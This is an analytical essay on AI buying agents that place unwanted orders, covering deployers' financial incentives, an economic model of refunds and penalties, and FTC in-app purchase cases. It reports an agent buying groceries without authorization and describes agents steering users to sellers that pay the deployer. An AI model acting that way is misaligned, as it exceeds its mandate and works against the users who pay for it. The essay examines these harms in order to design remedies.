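# When deployers profit from their agents' mistakes on users' behalf

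## What counts as a mistaken purchase, and how a company can earn from it

A buying agent is an AI system that chooses, orders or pays for things on a user's behalf. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, OpenAI and Perplexity have added checkout features to their chatbots, and Amazon has released Buy For Me, an agent that places orders with other merchants. Some of these systems' mistakes result in a charge on someone's card, and the company behind the agent sometimes keeps part of the money. The company then has less reason to prevent the next mistake. Regulators encountered the same problem years earlier with app stores, video games and phone bills.

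The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes a small case. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, then walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got a phone alert about a purchase on Instacart, a grocery delivery platform. Operator had spent $31.43, although he had never asked it to buy anything.

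Fowler lost most of that sum, though he did get the eggs. The grocer made a sale, Instacart collected its fees and a courier got paid. OpenAI, whose agent made the mistake, sold access to Operator through a flat $200 subscription, so Fowler paid it nothing extra for the order. If Instacart had run the agent, the request, the misreading and the bill could all have been the same, but the company responsible for the error would also have collected fees from it.

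### The deployer, the user and the mandate

The deployer is the company that offers users an agent or a purchasing system and sets how it works, including which shops the agent searches, when the agent has to stop and ask, and how a user gets money back. In the egg case, the deployer was OpenAI. A deployer doesn't have to make or sell the goods. An app store with no AI has a deployer in the same sense, which is why the older cases are worth studying.

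The user is the person the system acts for, and is usually also the account holder, whose card is charged. When a child plays a game on a parent's tablet, however, the child is the user and the parent is the account holder.

The mandate is what the user has told or allowed the agent to do, including any limits on price, item and time. Fowler's mandate was to search. Most mandates leave many details open. "Cheapest" might mean the price of the carton alone or the price including delivery, and the agent has to choose an interpretation or ask the user. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a hypothetical shopping agent that buys "within user-defined constraints" and alerts the user before any high-impact or irreversible decision. A mandate can therefore include instructions about when to check with the user as well as what to buy.

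The deployer normally holds both the shopper's instruction and the agent's order, but outsiders rarely see both. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Panelists there discussed how banks might verify the delegation.

A purchase made by software can bind the person it was made for. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted, covers "electronic agents", a term broad enough to include any automated system that acts without a person reviewing each step. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that buying agents can probably make binding transactions for their users. The user therefore has to pay unless they have some ground for undoing the purchase.

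### Four kinds of erroneous purchase

A mistaken purchase is any purchase the user did not want. There are four different kinds, and a remedy that works for one may do nothing about another.

An accidental purchase is one that the account holder triggers without meaning to buy. For example, a shopper tries to close a product page on her phone and touches the one-tap order button instead. Because she placed the order herself, it looks like any other sale in the deployer's records. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the electronic transactions act as letting a person avoid a transaction made through an electronic agent if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, even if the person made it.

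An unauthorized purchase is one that a person or an agent makes without the account holder's permission. The classic example is a child who runs up charges inside a game, the subject of a case that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) won against Amazon. Fowler's eggs were also an unauthorized purchase. They were a poor answer to his question, because Operator had already found a cheaper carton on another site (with a $20 minimum order), but he would have had grounds to complain about the missing permission even if the eggs had been a bargain.

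In a purchase outside the mandate, the user has authorized the agent to buy something, but the agent departs from the instructions. For example, a user asks for a dozen eggs for no more than $10, delivered by Friday, and the agent orders a $13 carton, orders two cartons, or gets the date wrong. Proving the error requires comparing the order with the instruction, so a vague instruction may make the error impossible to prove. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* lists clear liability for an agent that acts outside the customer's instructions among its suggested safeguards.

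In the last kind of mistaken purchase, the agent stays within its mandate but favors whatever pays the deployer. Suppose it has the same $10 limit and two suitable cartons of eggs are on sale, one at $6 and one at $9.50. The agent picks the second because its seller pays the deployer a commission. The user had said she would accept that price, and she will probably never hear about the $6 carton. The purchase counts as erroneous if she would have refused it after seeing both.

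Regulators already worry about this kind of steering. The CMA describes it as the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant", and warns that people may end up with products that are more profitable for a business and less suited to them. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a deployer that charges sellers for a listing, or prefers its own goods, may violate antitrust and consumer-protection law. But a single steered purchase is very hard to tell from an honest misjudgement, because faithful agents also pick the wrong product sometimes. The difference shows only across many orders, if the wrong picks keep favouring the sellers who pay.

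### How an error brings in money

A deployer profits most directly from mistaken purchases of its own goods. If a supermarket's agent orders two cartons of eggs instead of one, the supermarket earns a modest margin on the extra carton, equal to its price minus the cost of supplying it. A virtual item in a game costs almost nothing to supply, so the seller keeps nearly the whole price and earns about as much from an unwanted sale as from a wanted one.

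A deployer can earn indirectly through commission, when another seller supplies the goods and pays the deployer a share of each order, as in many marketplaces and app stores. If the share is a percentage, the deployer earns more when the agent chooses the more expensive carton. Listing fees are similar, but the seller may owe them whether or not anyone buys.

Deployers can also earn from usage charges. Some bill by the task, by the minute or by the amount of computing the agent uses. A wrong order uses computing just as a right one does, and cancelling it and starting again uses more. The sums may be small, but the shop's refund doesn't cover them, and the deployer keeps them unless it chooses to return them.

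Under a flat subscription, an error brings the deployer no direct revenue and may cost it money if the user complains to customer support or cancels. The deployer therefore has no reward for errors, but also no strong reason to prevent them. Operator bought the eggs under such a plan, and any loss to OpenAI was mostly embarrassment. A deployer that charges a monthly fee and also takes a commission on each order does earn from errors.

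Two quantities help in comparing these arrangements. The gain per error is the average amount the deployer keeps from an erroneous purchase after refunds and sanctions. The claim rate is the share of erroneous purchases for which the user notices the error, requests a refund and receives it. For example, a 5% commission on a $30 order is $1.50. If the claim rate is 40% and the deployer returns its commission whenever the user gets a refund, the gain per error before any sanctions is 90 cents, or $9 million over ten million erroneous orders.

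### Profit without intent

All of this can happen without the deployer wanting the errors. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, classifies the egg purchase as unintentional. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which were supposed to require confirmation before any purchase. Instacart had done nothing wrong and still collected its fees.

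A deployer can profit from mistaken purchases without intending to. For example, a team might test an extra confirmation screen that prevents some unwanted orders but also loses some wanted ones, because a few people give up halfway. The team's dashboard shows both effects as a single fall in sales, so the team drops the screen. Nobody decided to charge people for things they did not want, but the mistaken orders continue because they bring in revenue.

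This makes it hard to distinguish legally between steering and honest error, though the FTC has tried. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that manipulate their AI systems against consumers' expectations. The statement is mainly about ideological distortion and hardly mentions shopping, but its reasoning applies more broadly. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that the agency considers it likely to be deceptive for a company to steer outputs away from users' objectives without adequate disclosure, and that it includes profit among the possible motives. By contrast, the draft attributes a model's fabrications, or "hallucinations", to limits of technology and resources rather than to design decisions, and says they do not by themselves raise concerns under the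 FTC Act, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026).

A deployer that profits from errors it didn't design fits neither description well. Its resource limits are partly its own choice. If it knows that the agent misreads checkout pages and could fix the fault for a modest sum, but spends the money elsewhere, the "resource limitation" is a budget decision, partly shaped by the gain from each error.

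At a Reuters event in September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson compared an AI agent to a tool and criticised language that makes agents sound like persons, because it helps companies escape liability for outcomes they caused (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). He was speaking after a run of security incidents, but the same principle would also rule out blaming the agent for a mistaken purchase.

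Responsibility in the abstract is fairly clear. The harder, practical question is what makes a deployer reduce errors that earn it money. Some users will leave after a bad purchase, but only if they notice it and have somewhere better to go. Most of the other incentives come from law.

### The legal tools

In the United States, the main legal tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Unlike a deception claim, an unfairness claim doesn't require a misleading statement, omission or practice, so it suits cases where the deployer profited from a mistaken purchase without misleading the user.

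The definition of unfairness has three parts. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2018), the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", if that injury is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves", and if it is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition". Congress added this wording in 1994. It follows a letter that the FTC sent to two senators in 1980, and the letter is still the best guide to what the parts mean:

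- Substantial injury usually means lost money. Trivial or speculative harm does not count, but a small harm to a large number of people can. Most erroneous purchases are small, so a great deal rests on that allowance.
- An injury is not reasonably avoidable when the seller's conduct creates an obstacle to free choice, or takes advantage of one. The commissioners conceded that consumers could in some sense avoid almost anything, for example by hiring experts to test every product, and dismissed such precautions as often too expensive to be practicable.
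- Benefits count against the injury, and so do the costs of a remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. A deployer will argue here that confirmation screens slow everyone down.

Intent is not part of the test. In the Amazon case, the court noted that "the absence of deceit is not dispositive", a point the FTC stressed in its commentary on the ruling.

Express informed consent is a clear yes to a specific charge, given by the account holder after seeing the terms. This consent was missing in the Amazon case. The standard is harder to apply to a buying agent, because users delegate to avoid approving every charge. A user who says "keep the fridge stocked" has not agreed to any particular price.

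A refund returns the user's money, generally after the user has noticed the charge and asked for it back. In a chargeback, the cardholder disputes the payment and the bank reverses it, whether or not the seller agrees. Both depend on somebody complaining, so neither recovers money spent on purchases that nobody notices.

Disgorgement is an order to give up the gain from wrongdoing, with no added punishment. A refund instead returns what the user paid, so if the deployer earns a 5% commission, the refund is twenty times the disgorged amount.

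Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision involving AMG, the FTC can no longer get restitution directly under Section 13(b) of the Act, which lets it go straight to court, as Dynamis LLP's *Federal Trade Commission* explains. The agency can still seek money in other ways, and although intent may be irrelevant to whether a practice is unfair, whether consumers get money back can depend on what the company knew. The FTC's (2025) overview of its powers describes one route, in which the agency gets an administrative order and then sues. In the lawsuit, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If the company broke a specific FTC rule, the agency can seek redress whatever the company knew.

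A civil penalty is meant to deter, and a company pays it to the state on top of refunds. The U.S. Code sets a maximum of $10,000 per violation, which the FTC adjusts every year for inflation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. When courts set the amount for a knowing violation, they consider culpability, past conduct and ability to pay. A company owes a penalty only if it violated a final order against it, broke an FTC rule with actual or fairly implied knowledge that the rule forbade the conduct, or engaged in a practice that it actually knew the FTC had condemned in an earlier litigated case. A deployer that charges users without consent for the first time, where no such order, rule or earlier decision applies, owes no civil penalty under Section 5 itself.

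## A model of the deployer's incentive to prevent errors

Refunds, disgorgement and civil penalties take different amounts from a deployer that profits from mistaken purchases. A simple model can compare them by assuming that the deployer adds up what errors earn and cost it, and pays for a fix only if the fix saves more than it costs. Real companies have other motives too, but the model includes only the financial ones.

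Suppose an agent orders groceries, and the average erroneous purchase has a price P of $30, which the user pays. The deployer keeps a 10% commission, so its margin m is $3, and the shop gets the rest. The agent makes 20,000 errors a month, and a share r of them, called the claim rate, end in a refund. For $10,000 a month, the deployer could add a check that compares each order with the user's instructions and halves the number of errors. These numbers are illustrative, as are the claim rates of 5% and 60% used below.

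### How refunds change the gain per error

If no user gets a refund, the deployer earns $60,000 a month from errors. Suppose instead that the shop refunds every user who claims, and the deployer only has to return its commission on those orders. The deployer still keeps $3 on each error that nobody claims, so its average gain per error is m(1 − r). That is $2.85 at a claim rate of 5% and $1.20 at 60%.

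This gain can't be negative, because r can't exceed 100%. If every user got a refund, the deployer would break even. At a 60% claim rate, a deployer that added the check would pay $10,000 for it and lose $12,000 a month in commissions.

The result changes if the deployer has to refund the full price itself while the shop keeps its share. The deployer's gain per error is then m − rP, which is negative only when the claim rate r is greater than m/P. In the example, m/P is $3/$30, so the break-even claim rate is 10%.

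At a claim rate of 5%, the deployer pays an average of $1.50 in refunds per error and keeps $1.50, so its 20,000 errors earn it $30,000 a month. The check would halve the errors and lose the deployer $15,000 a month, so the deployer would turn it down even if it were free. At a claim rate of 60%, the deployer pays an average of $18 in refunds per error and loses $15. Errors cost it $300,000 a month, and the $10,000 check would save it $150,000.

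A claim rate just above the break-even point doesn't give the deployer enough reason to buy the check. The check costs $10,000 and prevents 10,000 errors, or $1 per error, so it pays for itself only if the deployer loses at least $1 on each error. That happens at a claim rate of about 13%. If the same check cost $50,000, the claim rate would have to be about 27%.

A full refund duty is much weaker when the deployer sells its own digital goods. Suppose a game company sells a $30 virtual item that costs it $1 to supply. Its margin is $29, so the break-even claim rate is 97%. Even at a claim rate of 60%, it earns $11 per error, or $220,000 a month from 20,000 errors. If the item cost nothing to supply, m would equal P and the formula would become P(1 − r), which can't be negative because a refund would only return what the company had gained.

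The claim rate has been fixed in the model so far, but the deployer partly controls it. The deployer writes the receipts, designs the refund page and decides how long users have to complain. In the grocery example, cutting the claim rate from 60% to 5% would turn a monthly loss of $300,000 into a profit of $30,000. That is a gain of $330,000, compared with only $140,000 from the check after its cost. Under a full refund duty, the deployer gains from preventing errors, but it can gain even more by making refunds hard to get.

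### Adding a penalty

Let F be the penalty for an erroneous purchase, and p the probability that the deployer has to pay it. The gain per error becomes m − rP − pF. If p is 10%, the average cost is the same whether the deployer pays for one error in ten or faces a one-in-ten chance of a case in which it has to pay for every error.

At a claim rate of 5%, a full refund duty leaves the deployer with $1.50 per error. The size of the penalty then determines what it does:

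- At $15, the average penalty is $1.50 and the gain per error is zero.
- At $25, the deployer loses $1 per error, and the check just pays for itself.
- At $285, the average penalty is $28.50. Together with the $1.50 in refunds, the deployer pays $30 per error, which is the user's whole loss.

A penalty of $285 per error comes to $5.7 million for 20,000 errors, or 95 times the commissions the deployer earned on them. The penalty is so high because most users never claim and the authorities usually don't act. If the claim rate were 60%, refunds would cost the deployer $18 per error, and a penalty of $120 would bring the total to $30.

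The calculation assumes that the item is worthless to the user. This assumption is often too strong, since a user who receives unwanted eggs can still eat them. If the eggs are worth $10 to her, her loss is $20 and the matching penalty at a 5% claim rate is $185.

The table gives the deployer's monthly gain or loss from 20,000 errors under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Gain per error | Claim rate 5% | Claim rate 60% |
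|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer returns its commission | m(1 − r) | +$57,000 | +$24,000 |
| Deployer refunds the full price | m − rP | +$30,000 | −$300,000 |
| Full refund, own digital goods (m = $29) | m − rP | +$550,000 | +$220,000 |
| Full refund plus a 10% chance of a $285 penalty | m − rP − pF | −$540,000 | −$870,000 |

### Where the penalty formula comes from

Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly in relation to accidents and crimes. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) starts with an injurer who faces no liability. He takes no care because it costs him money and brings him no benefit. Under strict liability, he pays for all the harm he causes, so he chooses the level of care that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and accidents.

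The level of care that minimizes the total cost of care and expected accident losses usually leaves some accidents. In Shavell's example, an accident causes a loss of 100 and happens with a probability of 15% if the injurer takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. The total cost is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so moderate care is best. By the same reasoning, a deployer shouldn't spend without limit to eliminate its last few errors.

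A deployer that earns money from errors has a worse incentive to prevent them than Shavell's injurer. If its gain per error is positive, it would refuse even a free change that reduced errors, whereas a careless driver, who gains nothing from a crash, would accept better brakes if they were free.

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Becker (1974) applied cost-benefit reasoning to offenders. In his model, a person commits an offense if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time. A higher probability of conviction or a larger punishment makes the offense less attractive. If the offender is indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the product of the two, so the state can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more. In the grocery example, a 1% chance of a $2,850 penalty costs the deployer the same on average as a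 10% chance of a $285 penalty.

Becker saw limits to this strategy. Judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. He also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model, that would mean offenders like taking risks, so rare but heavy fines would deter them less than the expected fine suggests. Small deployers, such as start-ups, may also not have enough money to pay a $5.7 million penalty.

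In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for an economics dictionary, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) state that when the probability of detection is fixed, the best fine is the harm divided by that probability, or h/p. An offender who faces this fine pays an amount equal to the harm on average, so he goes ahead only if he gains more than the victim loses. The $285 penalty follows the same rule, since it is the average uncompensated loss after refunds, $28.50, divided by the 10% probability of detection.

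Their survey also explains why the state has to get involved. When victims know who harmed them, the right to sue for damages is often enough, because it gives them a reason to act on what they know. Otherwise, public investigators have to find the culprit. Erroneous purchases don't quite fit either case, because the user can easily find out which company runs her agent but may not know that an error took place.

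### Why taking back the gain is not enough

Disgorgement makes the deployer give up its gain, however large the user's loss. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) compares this approach with charging an injurer for the harm.

If courts measure harm and gain correctly and always catch the offender, liability equal to the harm and liability equal to the gain can both deter acts that cause more harm than gain. But someone who must surrender exactly what he gained is indifferent between acting and refraining. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that he refrains, and note that liability slightly above the gain would make him strictly prefer refraining.

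If a court charges someone only what he gained from an act, a small underestimate of the gain can leave him with a reason to go ahead. Suppose the act earns him $1,000, but the court puts the gain at $950. He keeps $50, whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000. If the court charges for the harm instead, it can greatly underestimate the harm and still charge more than $1,000.

Polinsky and Shavell worked out an example with a million people, whose possible gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100. When courts could be wrong by up to a dollar about both, charging for the gain reduced social welfare by 32% compared with the ideal outcome, while charging for the harm reduced it by less than 1%. Even when courts could be wrong about the harm by up to $25, charging for it reduced welfare by only 4%.

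An estimate of a deployer's gain is likely to be off by more than 1%. The deployer's accounts record commissions on all orders together, so an investigator has to work out how many of those orders users didn't want. The deployer also has a reason to argue for a low estimate.

Uncertain enforcement is an even bigger problem. Polinsky and Shavell describe an act that brings a gain of $100 and has a 50% chance of causing a harm of $500. If the injurer surrenders his gain only when the harm occurs, he pays $50 on average and still comes out ahead. If he has to pay for the harm, he expects to pay $250, more than his gain, so he does not act. A deployer that gives up a $3 commission in one case out of ten pays 30 cents per error on average and keeps $2.70.

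Even perfect disgorgement wouldn't necessarily make a deployer prevent errors. Someone considering a harmful act can usually refrain for free, but a deployer has to spend money to make its agent more accurate. If its gain per error is zero, a deployer that spends $10,000 on a check that halves the errors saves nothing in return.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the gain. At the start of their paper, Polinsky and Shavell describe a person who fails to take a $1,000 precaution, and they treat the $1,000 he saved as his gain. On that definition, a deployer's gain includes the $10,000 it didn't spend on the check as well as its commissions. An order that takes back only the commissions lets it keep the $10,000.

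For cases where collecting money is expensive, Polinsky and Shavell suggest a compromise in which liability equals the gain plus enough extra to deter the offender even if the court underestimates the gain. In the grocery example, a $50 penalty would be enough to make the deployer buy the $10,000 check. But the deployer would buy a $100,000 check that prevented the same 10,000 errors only if the penalty was above $115, even though that check would spare users $300,000 in unwanted charges. If the deployer is instead charged for the whole harm, no regulator has to know in advance what the available fixes cost.

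### Multiplying damages when most errors go unclaimed

Higher payments to users could replace a public penalty. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award more than compensation if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The extra amount makes up for the cases in which the injurer escapes. If users successfully claim for only one error in twenty, and no regulator acts, each successful claimant would have to receive $600 for the deployer to pay an average of $30 per error.

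American courts would find the $600 award hard to justify, because $30 would be compensation and the other $570, nineteen times the loss, would be punitive damages. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, criticizes the Supreme Court for treating ten times the compensatory damages as a ceiling on punitive damages, which he thinks makes no economic sense. Under that ceiling, a claimant could receive at most $330, and the deployer would pay an average of $16.50 per error. This would be enough to make it buy the $10,000 check, but it would still pay only 55% of users' losses.

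Calandrillo also objects to reserving these awards for outrageous behavior and would grant them wherever a wrongdoer could escape liability. This matters for buying agents because a deployer can profit steadily from small mistakes without anyone behaving outrageously.

A full refund duty charges the deployer for every claimed error, however careful it was, while most civil penalties under the FTC Act depend on what the company knew. In their survey, Polinsky and Shavell identify two drawbacks of rules that depend on fault. First, an authority has to decide what proper behavior would have been, which takes more information than measuring the harm. Second, a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it does too much of the harmful activity. A deployer with a legally adequate confirmation screen could keep its commissions on the remaining errors and earn more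 by encouraging users to place more orders.

Mistaken verdicts weaken penalties further, because some companies that break the law escape punishment and some that obey it are punished anyway. Suppose that, among the deployers they investigate, the authorities wrongly clear 20% of those that broke the rules and wrongly punish 10% of those that followed them. Breaking the rules then raises the average penalty by only 70% of the intended amount, or about $20 per error instead of $28.50. Such mistakes seem likely when investigators must distinguish a steered purchase from an honest misreading.

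### Do customers and merchants already punish errors?

One objection to new penalties is that deployers already have enough reason to prevent errors. The law professor Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl make this case in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). They write that erroneous purchases are "in no one's interest", including the deployer's and the seller's. If an agent causes more returns or chargebacks, other companies can refuse its requests. A deployer that doesn't reduce its errors would face what they call "ecommerce ex-communication" by users and websites.

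Online commerce already has many protections. Marketplaces rate sellers and mediate disputes, and Amazon warns shoppers about products that people often return. In one example, a historian asks her agent for books on an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. The agent tries to buy a rare book for $24 million, but her card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit. In another example, a user buys a phonograph for $399. If she has asked her bank to alert her to any transaction above $250, she has a chance to stop the payment.

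These protections work well against large errors, but a $30 grocery order would neither exceed the credit limit nor trigger the $250 alert. Chargebacks apply to small purchases too, though few cardholders may think $30 is worth disputing.

Still, a modest risk of losing users can be enough to motivate the deployer. Suppose that a user who leaves costs the deployer $100 in future profit. At a 5% claim rate with full refunds, the deployer earns $1.50 per error. If one error in forty drives a user away, the average loss is $2.50 per error, and the $10,000 check pays for itself. A deployer with valuable long-term customers could therefore have a good reason to improve its agent even when few people ask for refunds. But users can leave over an error only if they notice it. If only the 5% who get refunds notice, half of them would have to leave to reach the one-in-forty rate.

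Merchants are a less reliable check than they appear. A shop loses money when a customer returns an order or a bank reverses the payment, but it makes its normal profit when the customer keeps an unwanted order. If the deployer pays for all the refunds, the shop may lose nothing. The shop has a reason to refuse the agent only if returns are frequent and expensive for it. When the deployer sells its own goods, there is no separate merchant to refuse the agent.

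Economists have also explained why competition may fail to eliminate charges that customers overlook. In a 2006 model by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, companies sell a cheap basic product and make their money on expensive extras, which some customers don't think about when they choose. A rival with honest prices may fail to win those customers by warning them, because a customer who understands the warning can often do better by staying with the old company, paying the low basic price and avoiding the extras.

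The same could happen with buying agents. Suppose serving each user costs $40 a year. One deployer charges $20 and earns the other $20 from mistaken purchases. A competitor prevents the mistakes and charges $40. Users who don't expect mistakes choose the cheaper agent. If the competitor runs ads warning them about the mistakes, they can keep the cheaper agent and start checking its orders, so the competitor may gain nothing from the ads.

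How well this argument applies depends on how hard the orders are to check. If a glance at a receipt is enough, informed users will stay with the cheap agent. But people use a buying agent largely to avoid such work. If checking a year's orders would take more than $20 worth of their time, informed users will prefer to pay for the reliable agent, and its deployer has good reason to advertise. Reputation could therefore work better for buying agents than for hotel minibars or printer ink, if someone can measure the agents' errors and users believe the results.

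Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Takeshi Murooka studied a related case, in which companies can't lower the advertised price below some floor. An agent offered for free is a plausible example, because a deployer that paid people to sign up would attract many who took the money and never shopped. Competition then can't return all the hidden profits to customers through lower prices, so each company keeps some and would lose them by exposing the practice. Exposure is less tempting when only a few companies share the market, since each has more hidden profit to lose. It is least tempting when the product is worth less than its full cost, since customers who learned the truth would stop buying from anyone.

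Desai and Riedl's argument is therefore strongest when errors are large or easy to see, users are free to switch, and independent merchants bear the cost of returns. The models of hidden charges fit better when errors are small, the agent is free or very cheap, and the deployer sells its own goods. Reputation does the least to prevent steering, because users who never see the cheaper product don't know to complain. Desai and Riedl themselves find that computer science's account of agents lacks the duty of loyalty that binds human agents, and they want developers to build that duty into their systems.

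### When pressure on the deployer goes too far

Stronger refund duties and penalties also have costs. Suppose the agent handles a million orders a month, of which 20,000 are errors and 980,000 are purchases that users wanted. If users claim refunds on 60% of the errors, a deployer that refunds the full $30 price pays $360,000 a month. If users also falsely claim refunds on 1% of the wanted purchases and keep the goods, the deployer pays another $294,000.

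Making the agent more accurate reduces genuine claims but not false ones. The deployer may respond to false claims by raising its fees or by asking for evidence before it pays. Evidence requirements discourage some dishonest users from claiming, but also honest ones, which lowers the claim rate and weakens the deployer's reason to prevent errors.

Users may also become less careful. Shavell's example assumes that only the injurer can prevent the accident, as when a plane crashes into a building. But a user can prevent some errors by setting a price limit or reading the confirmation message, and she has less reason to do so if she is sure of a full refund. Polinsky and Shavell note in their paper on gain and harm that the law generally limits damages for victims who made no reasonable effort to avoid the loss. It is unclear how much effort is reasonable for someone who uses an agent to save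 effort. Penalties paid to the state don't make users less careful, because they raise the deployer's costs without giving the user anything.

Preventing errors also risks preventing purchases that people want. Calandrillo warns that excessive damages push prices too high and sales too low. With buying agents, too many confirmation screens could also push sales too low.

Suppose a screen halves the number of errors but makes users abandon some orders they wanted. Each prevented error saves the user $30 and costs the deployer its $3 commission, a net gain of $27. Each wanted order that users abandon costs the deployer $3 and the user, say, $5 in convenience and enjoyment. Ignoring the shop's profits, the screen is worth having if users abandon no more than about 3.4% of wanted orders.

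A deployer that paid $30 per error in refunds and penalties would use a different threshold. It too would save $27 for each prevented error, but it would count only its own $3 loss on each lost order, not the user's $5. It would therefore keep a screen that lost up to 9% of wanted orders, unless enough annoyed users left for another agent.

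## Enforcement cases on unauthorized charges: app stores and phone bills

In 2014, the FTC took action against Apple, Google and Amazon over purchases that children made inside games on their parents' accounts. Apple and Google settled, while Amazon fought the case and lost in April 2016. Each store kept 30% of every sale and passed the rest to the game's developer, so it earned $3 on a $10 purchase whether or not the parent wanted it. That year, the FTC also brought similar cases against T-Mobile and AT&T, which kept at least 35% of the charges that outside companies put on customers' phone bills.

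Many of the games were free to download and made money from in-app purchases. Children could buy virtual coins, stars or acorns at prices from 99 cents to $99.99. In its complaint against Amazon, the FTC alleged that children playing Ice Age Village could spend acorns on one screen and buy more with real money on another that looked much the same. Parents reported that children who couldn't read had run up charges by pressing buttons at random. One mother told Amazon that her daughter had spent $358.42.

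### The Apple and Google settlements

Apple asked parents for a password without explaining what it would authorize. Entering it once approved the purchase on the screen and let the child keep buying for 15 minutes. According to the Federal Register's *Apple Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2014), at least tens of thousands of customers had complained since March 2011 about charges totaling millions of dollars.

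The FTC objected to Apple's failure to mention the window, not to the window itself. Two commissioners, Edith Ramirez and Julie Brill, wrote that Apple could have prevented the unwanted purchases by adding a few words to a prompt it already showed.

Under the settlement, Apple had to get express informed consent before billing anyone for an in-app purchase. The account holder had to signal agreement, such as by entering a password, close in time to both the purchase and a clear disclosure of the terms. Apple also had to design the process so that the person agreeing was likely to be the parent, not the child. It needed to show the disclosure only once per device.

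Apple also had to tell its customers about the refunds and pay back at least $32.5 million within a year. If parents claimed less than that, Apple owed the rest to the FTC. This minimum removed much of the incentive to make refunds hard to get, because a confusing refund page would have saved Apple money only if claims would otherwise have exceeded $32.5 million.

Google settled with the FTC in September 2014, agreeing to refund at least $19 million. The FTC alleged that Google at first required no password for in-app purchases. Google later added a password prompt, but allegedly did not tell parents that entering the password allowed further purchases for 30 minutes without it. According to the complaint, Google employees called the children's purchases "friendly fraud" and said they were a leading source of refunds.

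### Amazon's password prompts

When Amazon introduced in-app purchases in November 2011, children could buy without a password unless a parent had turned on parental controls. Complaints followed quickly, and by December internal messages described the situation as "near house on fire", a phrase the judge later attributed to Aaron Rubenson, an Amazon Appstore manager (Carrier Management, 2016).

In March 2012, Amazon began to require a password for single purchases of $20 or more. A child could still make any number of $19.99 purchases, and Amazon earned about $6 on each. An employee remarked at the time that a $99 purchase would upset customers more easily than a $20 one. The threshold therefore covered the errors that parents were most likely to notice and dispute, but not those more likely to stay profitable. A company that wanted to stop the worst harm first might have chosen the same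 threshold. But in internal emails in July 2012, employees again compared the complaints to a house on fire, and Amazon left the threshold in place for months afterwards.

The FTC told Amazon in August 2012 that it was investigating. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases* (2016), from February 2013 Amazon also asked for a password when someone tried to make a second purchase within five minutes of the first. But once a parent had entered the password, the child could often keep buying for the next hour, and the prompt didn't mention this.

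Amazon then began requiring a password for the first in-app purchase on its Kindle Fire tablets in May 2013, and revised the prompt in June 2014, according to *Amazon Found Liable For Billing Parents For Children's Unauthorized In-App Charges* (Fitzpatrick, 2016). Before the first purchase, the new prompt asked customers whether Amazon should require a password for every later one (Proskauer, 2016). The court later accepted that this version made clear to customers what they were agreeing to. The oldest Kindle tablets no longer received software updates, so children could still make purchases of up to $1 on them without a password.

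Amazon made the 2014 change shortly before the FTC voted to sue. According to the law firm Arent Fox's *Amazon Fights Injunction in FTC Action Over In-App Billing Practices*, Amazon said it believed that it already complied with the law, but voluntarily adopted the standard of consent in the Apple settlement. It also said that its earlier changes had greatly reduced complaints. Amazon's 30% share stayed the same throughout, so something else must have led it to improve the prompts. Complaints probably explain the March 2012 change, which came before the investigation. By Amazon's account, the Apple settlement contributed to the 2014 change.

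### Could a child authorize the purchase?

Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case in 2014, arguing in part that the children had apparent authority to buy. Apparent authority is the power to bind another person that arises when a third party reasonably believes that person granted it. Amazon argued that if a parent hands over a tablet linked to a credit card, the store may treat the child as acting for the parent.

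Judge John Coughenour refused to dismiss *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2014). He wrote that courts rarely find apparent authority on the consumer's side of an FTC case, and that he was "not inclined" to extend it to children without better legal support. He also rejected Amazon's complaint that "express informed consent" was a new legal standard, because courts use "consent" and "authorization" interchangeably and the statute's test for unfairness includes neither word.

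The order discusses one exception that may matter more for buying agents than the ruling on children. In *Towers World Airways* (1991), a company gave a pilot a credit card to buy fuel for its jet. He also used the card to fuel charter flights that the company had not agreed to pay for. The appeals court still held the company responsible, because the company had entrusted him with the card and fuel sellers customarily assumed that a pilot with such a card could use it.

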